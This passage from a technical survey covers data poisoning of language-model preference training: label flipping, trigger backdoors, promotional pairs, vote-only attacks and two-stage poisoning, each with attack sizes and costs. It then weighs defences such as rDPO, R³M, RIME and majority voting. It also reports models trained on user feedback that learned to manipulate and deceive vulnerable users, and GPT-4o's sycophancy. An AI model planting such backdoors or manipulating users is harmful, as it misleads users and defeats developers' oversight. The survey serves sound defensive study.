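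| 2,000 | 18 for A, 2 for B | Tie | 8 | 16 |
| 2,000 | 18 for A, 2 for B | B wins 90% | 16 | 160 |

In this example, better label efficiency therefore reduces the number of poisoned labels needed from 160 to 16, though they make up the same share of the total. At a minute per label, adding them takes about a quarter of an hour instead of nearly three hours.

A smaller label set makes steering easier for someone who can add pairs or votes from outside, because they can use all of them on the topic. It does little to help contractors who are assigned queries at random. If 40 contractors share the 20,000 queries evenly, each sees about five on the topic. One who answered all five dishonestly would reduce the gap only from 2.2 to 2.0, and it would take about 18 working together to produce a tie. With 2,000 labels, each contractor would still answer one query in 40, so a tie would still take nearly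 half of them.

### Choosing which labels to flip

In *RLHFPoison*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2023) tested label flipping on a LLaMA-7B model they trained with RLHF to give harmless answers. Their attack, RankPoison, flipped 5% of the labels to make the answers longer, which costs customers more if they pay by the token. The average answer grew from 63 to 86 tokens, and the poisoned model wrote a longer answer than the clean one on 73% of test prompts.

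Flipping the same number of labels, picked at random from those where the shorter answer had won, was less effective and easier to notice. Answers were longer on 57% of prompts, and the proportion of harmful answers rose from 7.4% to 13.7%, compared with 9.9% when RankPoison chose the labels.

The experiment gives the attacker far more power than one contractor would have. The dataset contains about 330,000 pairs, so 5% of it would be 16,500 labels, or 275 hours of work at a minute each. The attacker also has to choose which labels to flip from across the dataset, while a contractor sees only the queries they receive.

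In *SAFER* (2025), researchers flipped between 0.5% and 5% of a reward model's labels, choosing them using internal features related to safety. The reward model got worse at judging safety, but at some of these percentages it still judged ordinary chat about as well as a model trained on unaltered labels. A simpler way of choosing the labels damaged both abilities. With that method, one model's chat score fell from 89 to 58 as the share of flipped labels rose from 0.5% to 5%, a drop that a developer would almost certainly notice.

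Kusaka and colleagues asked how few flips could produce a given reward model. When the features are fixed, the fitted weights depend on the labels only through one total for each feature. Many different sets of labels give the same totals, so an attacker can look for the set that needs the fewest flips. This search can reduce the number of flips most when there are far more labels than features. With fewer labels than features, different sets of labels generally give different totals, so the search reduces the number of flips little or not at all. A developer who needs fewer labels could therefore be less exposed to this particular method.

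The theory assumes that the attacker knows the whole dataset and can set the probability of each answer, whereas a real labeller can only choose one answer. Kusaka and colleagues cite experiments by Junlin Wu and colleagues in which label flipping worked against reward models and existing defences gave limited protection.

### Pairs that promote a company or a cause

A marketing team might want a chatbot to praise its products or criticise a competitor's. In *Best-of-Venom*, Baumgärtner, Gao and colleagues (2024) tried to make a model mention each of six subjects, including Coca Cola, Pfizer and refugees, either positively or negatively. They added 3,500 pairs to a collection of 349,000 based on Reddit votes, a share of 1%. In a second test, they added 2,000 pairs to 44,000 comparisons of helpful answers, a share of 4.6%.

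On the smaller collection, a clean reward model preferred the promotional answer to people's original choice 22% of the time, compared with 88% after poisoning. On the Reddit data, the rate rose from 65% to 90%, so the reward model already tended to favour promotional answers before the attack. Accuracy on ordinary pairs stayed at about 72% and 73%, so a standard accuracy test would have shown nothing unusual.

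The policies, based on FLAN-T5 XXL, then wrote 32 answers to each prompt and trained on the one that the reward model scored highest. In most of the experiments, one round of this could double how often the policy mentioned the subject in the intended tone, though such mentions could still be uncommon if they were rare to begin with.

Baumgärtner and colleagues also put the promotional answers among the examples that the policy imitated before reinforcement learning. Using separate data for the two stages weakened the attack. The reward model can reward promotional answers only if the policy already produces some, and the imitation stage presumably made them more common.

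### Why triggers need fewer labels

Pathmanathan, Chakraborty and colleagues (2024), in *Is poisoning a real threat to LLM alignment?*, compared attacks with and without a trigger. They used DPO to train three models with about 7 billion parameters on 42,537 pairs about harmlessness. With a trigger, poisoning 0.5% of the pairs (about 212) was enough to make a model noticeably more harmful when the trigger appeared. Without a trigger, even an attacker who chose pairs well had to flip the labels of about 25% of them (10,600) to match the effect of flipping 50% at random.

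Honest labels are the main reason it is harder to make a model generally harmful than to make it harmful only when a prompt contains a trigger phrase. Thousands of honest labels favour safe answers, and an attacker who wants a generally harmful model has to outweigh them. Hardly any of them are for prompts containing the trigger phrase, so almost none directly contradict the attacker's labels on those prompts.

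The figure of 0.5% also depends on three conditions. First, the attacker chose the pairs using a copy of the model trained on the clean labels. With random pairs, the attack needed 4 to 5% of the data, or roughly 1,700 to 2,100 pairs. The best pairs for the attack differed between models. Mistral and Gemma had 22% of their top 0.5% in common, while Llama 2 had almost none in common with either.

Second, the attack worked best after several passes through the data. GPT-4 rated how harmful Llama 2's answers were, from 1 to 5, when the prompt contained the trigger. After five passes, the average was 3.42 when the attack used a well-chosen 0.5% of the pairs, almost the same as when it used a random 4%. After two passes, the average was only 2.09 with the well-chosen 0.5%, compared with 1.99 with a random 0.5%.

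Third, the attacker had to change the prompts as well as the labels. A contractor normally can't do that.

If a trigger already occurs naturally in prompts, an attacker only needs to flip labels. In another version of RankPoison, the trigger was a question beginning with "How". The poisoned model wrote longer answers than the clean one to 70% of these questions and to 54% of other prompts. Honest labels also cover many such questions, so this kind of trigger loses some of the advantage of a phrase that nobody else uses.

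A dialect can also be a trigger. In *Can Small-Scale Data Poisoning Exacerbate Dialect-Linked Biases in Large Language Models?*, Abbas, Awad and Tajeddine (2025) poisoned some of the example answers used to train a small Llama model, rather than preference comparisons. Poisoning 1% of the examples, or about 40, made the model's answers to prompts in African American English markedly more toxic, while its answers to the same prompts in standard American English changed comparatively little. People who write in that dialect would set off the behaviour without knowing a trigger existed.

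According to Abbas and colleagues, *PoisonBench* found that poisoned models often responded to variations of a trigger that were not in the training data. They also report that the effect of poisoning was log-linear in the share of poisoned data, and take this to mean that a small increase in that share can change behaviour disproportionately.

A model can learn an attacker's preference without fully acting on it. *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (2026) used DPO with 10% poisoned pairs to train two models to express hostility towards AI whenever the subject came up, even when the user hadn't asked for an opinion. The attack made hostile answers more common on new prompts, and the models still improved on a benchmark of helpfulness and harmlessness. But the preference they learned from the training pairs carried over only partly to the answers they wrote. The same gap appeared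 when DPO failed to teach a Brazilian Portuguese model to refuse.

### Attacks on two stages at once

Developers may get the example answers and the comparisons they use to train a language model from different sources. Sanderson, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training*, tested whether poisoning one set of data can make poison in the other more effective. They tried to make a model comply with harmful requests when the prompt contained a trigger.

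With 2% of the refusal examples poisoned, the model complied with more than 90% of harmful requests that included the trigger. When only the examples were poisoned, clean training with DPO or PPO brought this close to zero, but the combined attacks showed that the backdoor was still present, though inactive.

With DPO on the smallest model, Qwen3 1.7B, an attacker who poisoned only the comparisons had to poison 2% of them for the attack to work every time. If the attacker also poisoned 0.5% of the refusal examples, poisoning 1% of the comparisons was enough for a success rate near 100%.

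The 0.5% is a share of the 4,500 refusals, so it comes to about 23 examples, or 0.09% of the 24,500 examples in that stage. Poisoning them roughly halved the number of poisoned comparisons needed, from 2% of the pairs to 1%. That is a drop from about 850 pairs to about 425 if Sanderson and colleagues used the same 42,537 pairs as Pathmanathan and colleagues.

With RLHF, poisoning 5% of the reward model's labels had little effect by itself, but it worked when the attacker also poisoned 2% of the refusal examples, about 90 in all. Neither attack works alone, probably because a well-trained policy almost never complies, so the reward model has no compliance to reinforce. The poisoned examples teach the policy to comply when the trigger appears, and the poisoned reward model then keeps training from removing that behaviour.

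DPO is more vulnerable than RLHF to an attack on comparisons alone because it trains directly on the harmful answers in the pairs. Pathmanathan and colleagues also suspect that RLHF's separate reward model protects it against carefully chosen poisoned data, though they found RLHF and DPO about equally vulnerable when the poisoned data was chosen at random. A developer who tests each dataset separately could still judge both safe when their combination isn't.

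### Votes alone

In *LLM Hypnosis*, Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025) studied an attacker who can only write prompts and vote on the model's answers. They simulated this attacker's votes, mixed them with ordinary feedback and trained Zephyr-7B, an open model, mainly with KTO. In the standard setup, 200 of the 2,000 training examples came from the attacker.

To find out whether the model had learned a false claim, they first asked it to choose between a true statement and a false one:

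- The model chose a false description of an invented animal 5% of the time before the attack, and 51% or 65% afterwards, depending on the attacker's prompts.
- It chose false financial news 34% of the time before the attack and 81% afterwards.
- It chose insecure code over secure code 53% of the time after the attack.

Random guessing would score 50% on this test, so the results of 51% and 53% mean that the model no longer reliably chose the right answer, but not that it consistently favoured the wrong one. On financial news, the untouched model was already wrong 34% of the time, which leaves only weak evidence that it knew the subject beforehand. Hillel and colleagues attribute these errors to small models' tendency to make things up when a question is ambiguous, and argue that the high baseline makes their result conservative. The baseline could also mean that the model had no firm knowledge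 of the subject and was easy to steer towards either answer.

The attack mostly failed to teach false facts when the model was asked open questions, which are closer to how people use a chatbot. With up to 5,000 training examples, up to 40% of them poisoned, the model went back to its original answers about the invented animal and the financial news. In a preliminary test with 5,000 poisoned examples out of 10,000, 16% of the model's answers contained the false claim. But an attacker who could write the training answers directly got the model to repeat falsehoods in 93% of open answers with only 10% of the examples poisoned.

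The attack worked much better with code. In the standard setup, with 200 poisoned examples, the model wrote a particular security flaw into 60% of its open-ended solutions. Hillel and colleagues think it is easier to make a model favour something it already knows how to do than accept a claim that contradicts its knowledge. This fits the earlier account of labels as selecting among existing behaviours, since insecure code is common in ordinary text and the invented animal never appears there.

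The researchers repeated the invented-animal test with DPO and describe the effect as comparable, but the model chose the false description only 11% of the time and repeated it in 5% of open answers. Votes changed behaviour with both training methods, though by very different amounts.

According to the paper, a single user could carry out the attack. One person could realistically cast a few hundred votes, but the experiment assumes the developer trains on them without filtering. A limit of 200 votes per account, like the one Ouyang and colleagues set for prompts, would still allow the whole standard attack.

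### Whether the count or the share matters

| Study | Attacker's access | Model | Poisoning share and count | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues, RankPoison | Flips labels | LLaMA-7B | 5%, up to about 16,500 | Longer answers on 73% of prompts |
| Baumgärtner and colleagues | Adds pairs and example answers | FLAN-T5 | 1% (3,500) or 4.6% (2,000) | Reward model favours promotional answers 88–90% of the time |
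| Pathmanathan and colleagues | Flips labels and adds a trigger | Llama 2 7B | 0.5% (212) | Harmful answers when the trigger appears |
| Pathmanathan and colleagues | Flips labels, no trigger | Mistral 7B | 25% (10,600) | As harmful as 50% random flips |
| Sanderson and colleagues | Flips labels and adds a trigger | Qwen3 1.7B | 2% (about 850) | Attack always succeeds |
| Sanderson and colleagues | The same, plus 23 poisoned examples | Qwen3 1.7B | 1% (about 425) | Attack nearly always succeeds |
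| Hillel and colleagues | Votes only | Zephyr-7B | 10% (200) | Insecure code in 60% of open answers |

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, found that the number of poisoned documents needed to plant a backdoor stayed nearly constant as the training dataset grew. They pretrained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters on 6 to 260 billion tokens of text, and found the same pattern in smaller experiments with fine-tuning. For backdoors, then, the poisoned share that most of these studies report may overstate how much poison an attacker would need to corrupt a larger dataset.

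Hillel and colleagues reached a similar conclusion about votes. With 100 poisoned examples among 10,000 ordinary ones, the model still chose the false financial news 73% of the time, up from 34% before the attack.

Theoretical work on comparisons suggests the opposite. *Policy Teaching via Data Poisoning in Learning from Human Preferences* (2025) analyses an attacker who adds pairs to make the system learn a particular policy. According to a summary of its results by Yang, Xu and Lai in *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* (2026), the number of pairs the attacker must add grows in proportion to the size of the original dataset.

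Yang and colleagues prove a related limit for label flipping. They study a simplified version of DPO in which the policy depends on a weighted sum of fixed features. Training stops where the gradient, the direction in which the loss would change fastest, is zero. To make the system learn the attacker's policy, the flips have to cancel the gradient that the honest labels produce at that policy. Each flip changes the gradient by a fixed amount of at most 2β, so

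number of flips ≥ (size of the honest gradient at the attacker's policy) / 2β

The honest gradient is a sum over all the labels, so if the dataset grows tenfold with the same mix, the gradient and the minimum number of flips both grow about tenfold. Similarly, in the 200-label example, it takes 80 flips to cancel the honest majority.

The findings are compatible if honest labels can cancel poisoned ones only when they bear on the same behaviour, so that the attacker's influence depends on their share of the relevant labels rather than of all labels. Suppose the attacker has added 160 labels to the 200 on one topic and produced a tie. If the developer collects 180,000 more labels on unrelated subjects, the poisoned share of all labels falls to 0.08%, but the topic is still tied. If the new labels also include 1,800 on the topic, with the same 90% majority for A, then A wins 83% of the time.

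If nobody else uses a trigger phrase, the attacker supplies nearly all the relevant examples, whatever the size of the dataset. This would explain the constant count in pretraining. Hillel and colleagues offer a similar explanation for votes, suggesting that ordinary feedback is too unrelated to the false claim to cancel it. Their ordinary feedback came from UltraFeedback, a general collection, and they did not test the effect of hundreds of honest users voting on the same financial questions.

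A more label-efficient method can use a smaller dataset, which affects the two kinds of attack differently. On a topic that honest people also label, there are fewer honest labels to outweigh, so the attacker needs fewer labels. A backdoor may need about as many poisoned labels as before, and they would then be a larger share of the data. The 212 pairs that were 0.5% of 42,537 would be 5% of a dataset a tenth the size, and an auditor checking 100 random pairs would expect to see five of them. But a method that learns more from each honest label may also learn more from each poisoned one, in which case backdoors would need fewer labels too. None of these studies tested this by comparing training methods with different label efficiency.

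### Votes without an attacker

All of these attacks were experiments on models the researchers trained themselves, not documented cases of someone deliberately poisoning a deployed system's preference data. Hillel and colleagues note that commercial systems may have safeguards they couldn't evaluate, and they contacted major providers about the weakness. A real attack could be hard to recognise, because dishonest votes look like a difference of opinion and the developer may never discover the trigger.

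Even without an attacker, user votes may have helped make GPT-4o sycophantic after OpenAI's April 2025 update. Users were presumably honest about which answers they liked, but honest votes can't offset an error that the voters share. If flattery changes 1% of a million votes, it adds 10,000 votes in the same direction, 50 times as many as the attacker cast in Hillel and colleagues' standard setup.

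OpenAI changed several things at once, so it's unclear how much of the sycophancy came from votes. *Targeted Manipulation and Deception Emerge in LLMs Trained on User Feedback* (2024) studied user feedback more directly, in simulations of practical chatbot use. Training models to maximise positive feedback reliably led to manipulation, deception and extreme sycophancy. The models learned to direct this behaviour at the users most vulnerable to it.

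A policy can learn to manipulate only the users who reward it, because its answer depends on what the user writes. Suppose 1% of users give manipulative answers a thumbs-up and the rest give them a thumbs-down. A policy that treated everyone alike would get less approval by manipulating. But if the conversation shows which group a user belongs to, the policy can get the most approval by manipulating the 1% and helping everyone else. Signs of vulnerability then trigger manipulation, even though nobody set them up to do so. A tester who read 100 random conversations would have a 37% chance of seeing none with a vulnerable user.

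Letting paid annotators overrule users' votes reduced or removed the harmful behaviour in some settings, but in others it made the manipulation more sophisticated and harder to detect.

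## Learning reliably from corrupted labels

Wrong labels can come from people who are tired, confused or dishonest, and they look the same in the data. Random mistakes are the easiest to correct because they are equally common on every query. Suppose people prefer A to B with probability p, and mistakes reverse a random fraction e of the labels. The share of labels favouring A is then

(1 − e)p + e(1 − p) = (1 − 2e)p + e

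If people prefer A to B 90% of the time and 10% of the labels are flipped at random, A wins 82% of the recorded comparisons. In the Bradley-Terry model, this shrinks the score gap from 2.2 to 1.5, but A still scores higher, as it would for any flip rate below one half. At a flip rate of one half, the labels split evenly whatever people prefer.

### Correcting for a known rate of mistakes

A developer who knows e can reverse this calculation. Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, build the correction into the DPO loss. Let L be the ordinary loss on a label as recorded, and L′ the loss if the label were the other way round. Their method, rDPO, minimizes

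((1 − e)L − eL′) / (1 − 2e)

With a score gap of 1, the ordinary loss is 0.31 for a label that agrees with the scores and 1.31 for one that contradicts them. If e is 10%, the corrected losses are 0.188 and 1.438. If the true label agrees with the scores, the recorded label is correct 90% of the time and reversed 10% of the time. The average corrected loss is then 0.9 × 0.188 + 0.1 × 1.438, or 0.31, which equals the ordinary loss for the true label.

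Dividing by 1 − 2e also magnifies the random variation in the labels. Because the typical error falls only with the square root of the number of labels, rDPO needs about 1/(1 − 2e)² times as many labels for the same guarantee. That is 1.6 times as many if 10% of labels are wrong, 2.8 times at 20%, 6.3 times at 30% and 25 times at 40%. The increase can be larger when one option is clearly better. At a gap of 3, for example, a 10% mistake rate cuts the Fisher information per label to about a quarter.

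An older method, conservative DPO or cDPO, adds the two losses instead of subtracting one from the other:

(1 − e)L + eL′

This stops the policy from becoming too confident about any single label, but it shrinks the gap a second time. In the example, mistakes had already reduced A's win rate from 90% to 82%, and cDPO would learn a rate of 76%.

Chowdhury and colleagues tested these methods by training GPT-2 to write positive film reviews. A sentiment classifier supplied 10,000 labels, and they flipped 40% of them at random. The reviews then scored 0.88 on average with DPO, 0.83 with cDPO and 0.99 with rDPO. The rDPO score matched that of DPO trained on correct labels. By the formula, the 10,000 labels were worth only about 400 correct ones, so the task was probably easy. The researchers had also removed pairs with nearly equal scores.

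rDPO did less well in later tests. *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) flipped 10% to 30% of labels at random and measured how often each policy beat one trained with DPO on the original labels. The average win rate was 40.7% for DPO, 45.3% for rDPO and 36.8% for cDPO, even though rDPO and cDPO were given the true flip rate. The paper's own method, which gives less weight to labels that seem unreliable, won 53% to 55% of the time. Undoing the flips could at best have tied with the policy trained on the original labels, so the method must have helped in some other way, perhaps by also giving less weight to original labels that were wrong.

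*CompassDPO* (2026) flipped up to 30% of safety labels. rDPO and cDPO slowed the resulting decline in performance but didn't prevent it. The paper's own method did better than the others but also got worse as the flip rate rose.

### Why the correction fails against an attacker

The correction assumes that every label is equally likely to be wrong, but an attacker can concentrate wrong labels on one topic. In the earlier example, 200 of 20,000 labels concerned one topic, and 160 flips left 20 labels for A and 180 for B. The flips were only 0.8% of all labels but 80% of those on the topic. A developer who knew the overall rate exactly and corrected for it would raise B's estimated win rate from 90% to 90.7%, slightly strengthening the attack.

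Chowdhury and colleagues acknowledge that when a label is flipped, rDPO pushes the policy harder in the wrong direction than DPO does. This is harmless on average when mistakes are random, because most labels are right, but not on the attacked topic, where most labels are wrong.

If the attacker always controls a fixed share of the labels, even an unlimited number of labels may not be enough. Suppose one population prefers A 55% of the time and another prefers B 55% of the time. An attacker who can flip 5% of the labels can make both populations appear evenly split. No method can then determine from the labels alone which option a population prefers.

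### Finding labels that don't fit

Instead of correcting every label in the same way, developers can look for labels that contradict the rest. Bukharin, Hong and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback*, give each label its own adjustment δ:

P(chosen preferred to rejected) = σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected) + δ)

R³M gives each label an adjustment δ, and a penalty of λ|δ| keeps most adjustments at zero. If a label strongly contradicts the scores, a positive δ can account for it, so the scores don't have to move as far. At the best δ, any one label's effect on the scores has a strength of at most λ. With the ordinary loss, that strength is the probability that the reward model gives to the opposite answer. This is nearly 1 for a label that contradicts a large score gap, so a λ of 0.5 cuts such a label's effect by about half.

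Bukharin and colleagues tested R³M on simulated robots with simulated labels. In one test, they flipped the labels on the pairs with the largest true differences. They describe this as extreme human error, but it is also closer to what an attacker might do than random flipping is. The table gives the policy's return as a fraction of the return that reinforcement learning achieved with the true reward.

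| Share of labels flipped | HalfCheetah, ordinary loss | HalfCheetah, R³M | Ant, ordinary loss | Ant, R³M |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6.25% | 0.94 | 0.90 | 0.88 | 0.92 |
| 12.5% | 0.84 | 0.87 | 0.75 | 0.82 |
| 25% | 0.09 | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0.26 |

At 25%, both methods nearly failed. R³M helped more when mistakes were random and most common on near-ties. At the highest rate of such mistakes, it raised the result from 0.79 to 0.89 on HalfCheetah and from 0.53 to 0.66 on Ant.

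They also bound the error in the learned scores. If s of the n labels are corrupted and there are m scores to learn, the average squared error in the gaps is at most

(4/γ²) × (4s/n + Cm/n)

where γ and C are constants. If an attacker contributes 200 labels and no more, 4s/n shrinks towards zero as honest labels accumulate. If 1% of labels are always corrupted, it stays at 0.04, however many labels the developer collects. The bound doesn't show that R³M is better than the ordinary loss, though. The proof sets the penalty so high that the best δ is zero for every label, which makes the two methods identical.

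*RIME* (Cheng, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) discards suspicious labels and reverses the most suspicious ones. It discards a label if the reward model gives the recorded answer too low a probability, and this limit becomes stricter during training. If the probability is below one in 1,000, it reverses the label instead. This relies on the tendency of neural networks to learn general patterns before they memorize individual wrong labels. Since early filtering mistakes could accumulate, RIME first trains the reward model to predict the exploration reward that PEBBLE uses.

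When 30% of labels were flipped at random, a simulated robot arm trained with RIME pressed a button 80% of the time, compared with 22% for one trained with PEBBLE. Adding label smoothing, the idea behind cDPO, to PEBBLE raised its success rate only to 28%.

Cheng and colleagues also asked five students with no knowledge of robotics to teach Hopper a backflip. Nearly 40% of their answers disagreed with a reward function that experts had written for the task. RIME still learned repeated backflips from 100 labels and did much better than PEBBLE. If the disagreements had been random mistakes, 100 labels would have carried at most about 3 bits of information. Most of the disagreements were therefore probably on pairs that barely differed, or reflected reasonable differences of opinion about what makes a good backflip.

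*Corruption Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (2024) uses a different approach called trimming. The developer estimates the largest share of the data that could be corrupt. The method then leaves out that share and keeps the labels that a single reward function can fit best.

All these filters depend on honest labels outnumbering false ones about the same behaviour. On the attacked topic, the 20 remaining labels for A are the outliers, so a filter could remove the only honest evidence. With a backdoor, there may be hardly any honest labels that contradict the false ones.

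Filters can also remove minority opinions. On two public datasets with no added flips, R³M adjusted 1.2% of the dialogue labels and 10.8% of the summary labels. The language model Claude 3 agreed with these labels less often than with the others, but that doesn't prove they were mistakes.

### Wrong models and suspicious features

Some methods described as robust address problems other than corrupted labels. In *Doubly Robust Alignment for Large Language Models*, Xu, Ye and colleagues (2025) estimate how often people would prefer a new policy's answers to those of the reference policy, which wrote the answers in the data. They correct a preference model's predictions using the differences between the labels and those predictions. The estimate approaches the right value as data accumulate if either the preference model or the assumed reference policy is correct.

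This correction helps when people's choices don't follow the Bradley-Terry model, for example when their preferences form a cycle. It doesn't help with flipped labels, because it treats them as true preferences. If the preference model correctly predicted that A would win 90% of the time, but an attacker had reduced A's recorded share of wins to 50%, the correction would move the estimate towards 50%.

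*SAFER* instead uses the features inside a reward model to find suspicious pairs. An additional network separates the reward model's internal activity into 16,384 features, each intended to represent one recognisable kind of content. The researchers selected 32 features whose activity differed between chosen and rejected answers and that GPT-4o rated as highly relevant to safety. On a sample of 500 features, GPT-4o and human annotators gave the same rating more than 80% of the time.

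The researchers had used these features to choose which labels to flip in their attack. As a defence, they ranked the pairs by how strongly each label favoured safe behaviour and discarded the lowest-ranked. They report that this improved the reward model's results on safety tests. However, the method screens only for a quality chosen in advance, so a search for unsafe labels probably wouldn't find labels promoting a soft drink. The features also come from a reward model trained on the same labels that may be corrupted.

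### Checks during collection

Developers can make corruption easier to detect by changing how they collect labels, for example by asking three people the same question and keeping the majority answer. If each person is independently wrong 10% of the time, the majority is wrong 2.8% of the time. For random mistakes alone, this is inefficient because each query takes three labels, whereas correcting the loss takes only about 1.6 times as many labels in total.

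Repeated labelling is more useful against dishonest people because it shows who disagrees with everyone else. Two honest contractors who are each wrong 10% of the time agree on 82% of clear questions. Someone who always chose the wrong answer would agree with an honest contractor on only 10%. But a contractor who lied on five of 500 questions, all on one topic, would agree with an honest contractor on about 81%, which is too close to 82% to notice.

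Developers can also mix in queries whose answers they already trust. With 100 trusted labels on the attacked topic, they could measure A's true win rate of 90% with a typical error of 3 percentage points, so a recorded rate of 50% would stand out. But checking 100 topics this way would take 10,000 trusted labels, and they would have to think of the right topics.

Limits on individual influence work best if they apply to each topic. In the example, with a limit of five votes per topic, one person would need 32 accounts to add the 160 labels needed for a tie.

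Testing the policy after training requires no assumption about which labels are wrong. If a harmful behaviour appears on 1% of ordinary prompts, 300 random tests have a 95% chance of revealing it, but even thousands of tests may miss a backdoor.

### Labellers who exaggerate

People don't have to be malicious to give false labels. If the developer combines everyone's preferences, a person can gain by exaggerating. Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, give an example with two labellers, which can be illustrated with two chatbot answers:

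| | Brevity | Politeness |
|---|---|---|
| Answer A | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Answer B | 0.75 | 0 |

One person cares only about brevity and the other only about politeness. Option A gives them a combined value of 1 and option B gives them 0.75, so the system chooses A if both are honest. But if the first person pretends to dislike politeness as much as they like brevity, A's reported total falls to 0.5 while B's stays at 0.75. The system then chooses B, which raises the first person's actual value from 0.5 to 0.75 and lowers the other person's from 0.5 to 0.

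With more labellers, one person can do far more damage. Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, a single strategic labeller can make the policy an existing method learns almost arbitrarily bad.

A method is strategyproof if nobody can get a result they like better by misreporting their preferences. Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that, without further assumptions, a strategyproof method with k labellers achieves at most 1/k of the best possible average benefit in the worst case. The proof builds on a classic theorem about voting, which implies that such a method must either always follow one labeller or always choose between the same two options.

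They avoid this limit by assuming that the policy can adjust each relevant feature independently. Their method fits separate feature weights for each labeller and takes the median of each weight across labellers. Suppose five people's weights on accuracy are 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5. If the last person reports 500 instead, the average rises from 3 to 102, but the median stays at 3. They also evaluate policies pessimistically, as Zhu and colleagues do.

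The median loses accuracy because it ignores how strongly people feel. If three people slightly dislike jokes (a weight of −1 each) and two love them (10 each), the average weight is 3.4 but the median is −1. A policy based on the median would avoid jokes, even though including them would bring more total benefit.

When each of k people gives n labels and there are d features, the bound on lost benefit is roughly

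√(d/k) + k√(d/n)

leaving out constants, logarithms and how well the labels cover the best policy's behaviour. The term √(d/k) reflects the difference between the median and the average, and more labels from the same people don't reduce it. The other term is the cost of estimating each person's weights separately. With 40 people and 500 labels each, it is about 250 times √(d/20,000), the corresponding error from fitting one reward model to all the labels. The bound is probably loose when people mostly agree, and Kleine Buening and colleagues support it with proofs, not experiments.

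The method is only approximately strategyproof, and the most someone can gain by lying is roughly proportional to √(d/n). Collecting fewer labels from each person therefore weakens the protection. The guarantee also requires every person's labels to cover the full range of possible policies. A selection rule that picks only the best-looking answers for labeling needs fewer labels partly because it gives up that coverage.

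Strategyproofness doesn't protect against harmful preferences that people report honestly, such as wanting the system to spread propaganda. The median limits the effect of people with such preferences while they are a minority, but one person can become a majority by using many accounts.

### Spending labels on information or protection

Methods that save labels can depend more on each label being right. Cheng and colleagues compared PEBBLE with three methods that build on it to save more labels, including SURF. Averaged across rates of random label flips from 10% to 30%, PEBBLE's scores were higher than those of all three methods on each of six tasks. On a walking task, PEBBLE scored 692 and SURF scored 211. SURF trains on shorter clips and on its own pseudo-labels, so one wrong label can affect many training examples.

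Extra labels can offset some of the damage from wrong ones. With 500 labels on the same walking task, RIME scored 909 when 10% were wrong and 493 when 30% were wrong. With 1,000 labels, 30% of them wrong, it scored 741. The 1/(1 − 2e)² formula suggests that fully offsetting the rise from 10% to 30% would take four times as many labels, though RIME filters labels instead of using that correction.

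Active selection creates a further conflict because it chooses questions whose answers will change the reward model, and false answers change it too. In the earlier three-model example, suppose the model that gave A a 90% chance of winning is right. One false answer reduces its probability from 33% to 7%, and it then takes three honest answers in favour of A to make it the most likely model. The same false answer on a pair where all three models predicted 50% would have left their probabilities unchanged.

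A false answer can also affect later queries. If it makes the models agree, the system may stop asking about that behaviour and never collect the honest answers that would correct it. But if false and honest answers conflict, the models may disagree more, leading the system to ask more questions and perhaps expose the attack. Cheng and colleagues chose queries by disagreement in all their main comparisons, but they flipped labels at random, so their results don't show which effect is stronger against an attacker.

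When the number of labels is fixed, labelling the same query repeatedly leaves fewer labels for new queries. For example, 40 contractors who each give 150 labels provide 6,000 in total. Suppose active selection makes each query as useful as three random ones.

| Plan | Different queries | Equivalent random queries | Final answers one dishonest contractor decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| One label per query | 6,000 | 18,000 | 150, or 2.5% |
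| Three labels, clear questions | 2,000 | 6,000 | 27, or 1.4% |
| Three labels, near-ties | 2,000 | 6,000 | 72, or 3.6% |

With three labels per query, the dishonest contractor decides the result only when the other two disagree. They disagree 18% of the time on clear questions, which honest people answer correctly 90% of the time, and 48% of the time on near-ties, where honest people split 60 to 40.

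Asking each question three times therefore uses up the threefold saving from selection. On clear questions, the majority answers are more accurate, so each is worth about 1.4 times as much by the formula, but the total is still less than half of what single labels provide. On near-ties, the contractor decides a larger share of the final answers than with single labels. Majority voting is therefore least effective with a selection rule that favours near-ties. Expected information gain works better with majority voting because it favours questions people can answer clearly.

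A developer could instead repeat only the queries whose answers change the reward model most. If the 500 most influential queries each received three labels and the rest received one, the same 6,000 labels would cover 5,000 different queries instead of 6,000. An attacker could still spread false labels across the other 4,500, but each false label would have less effect on what the system learns.
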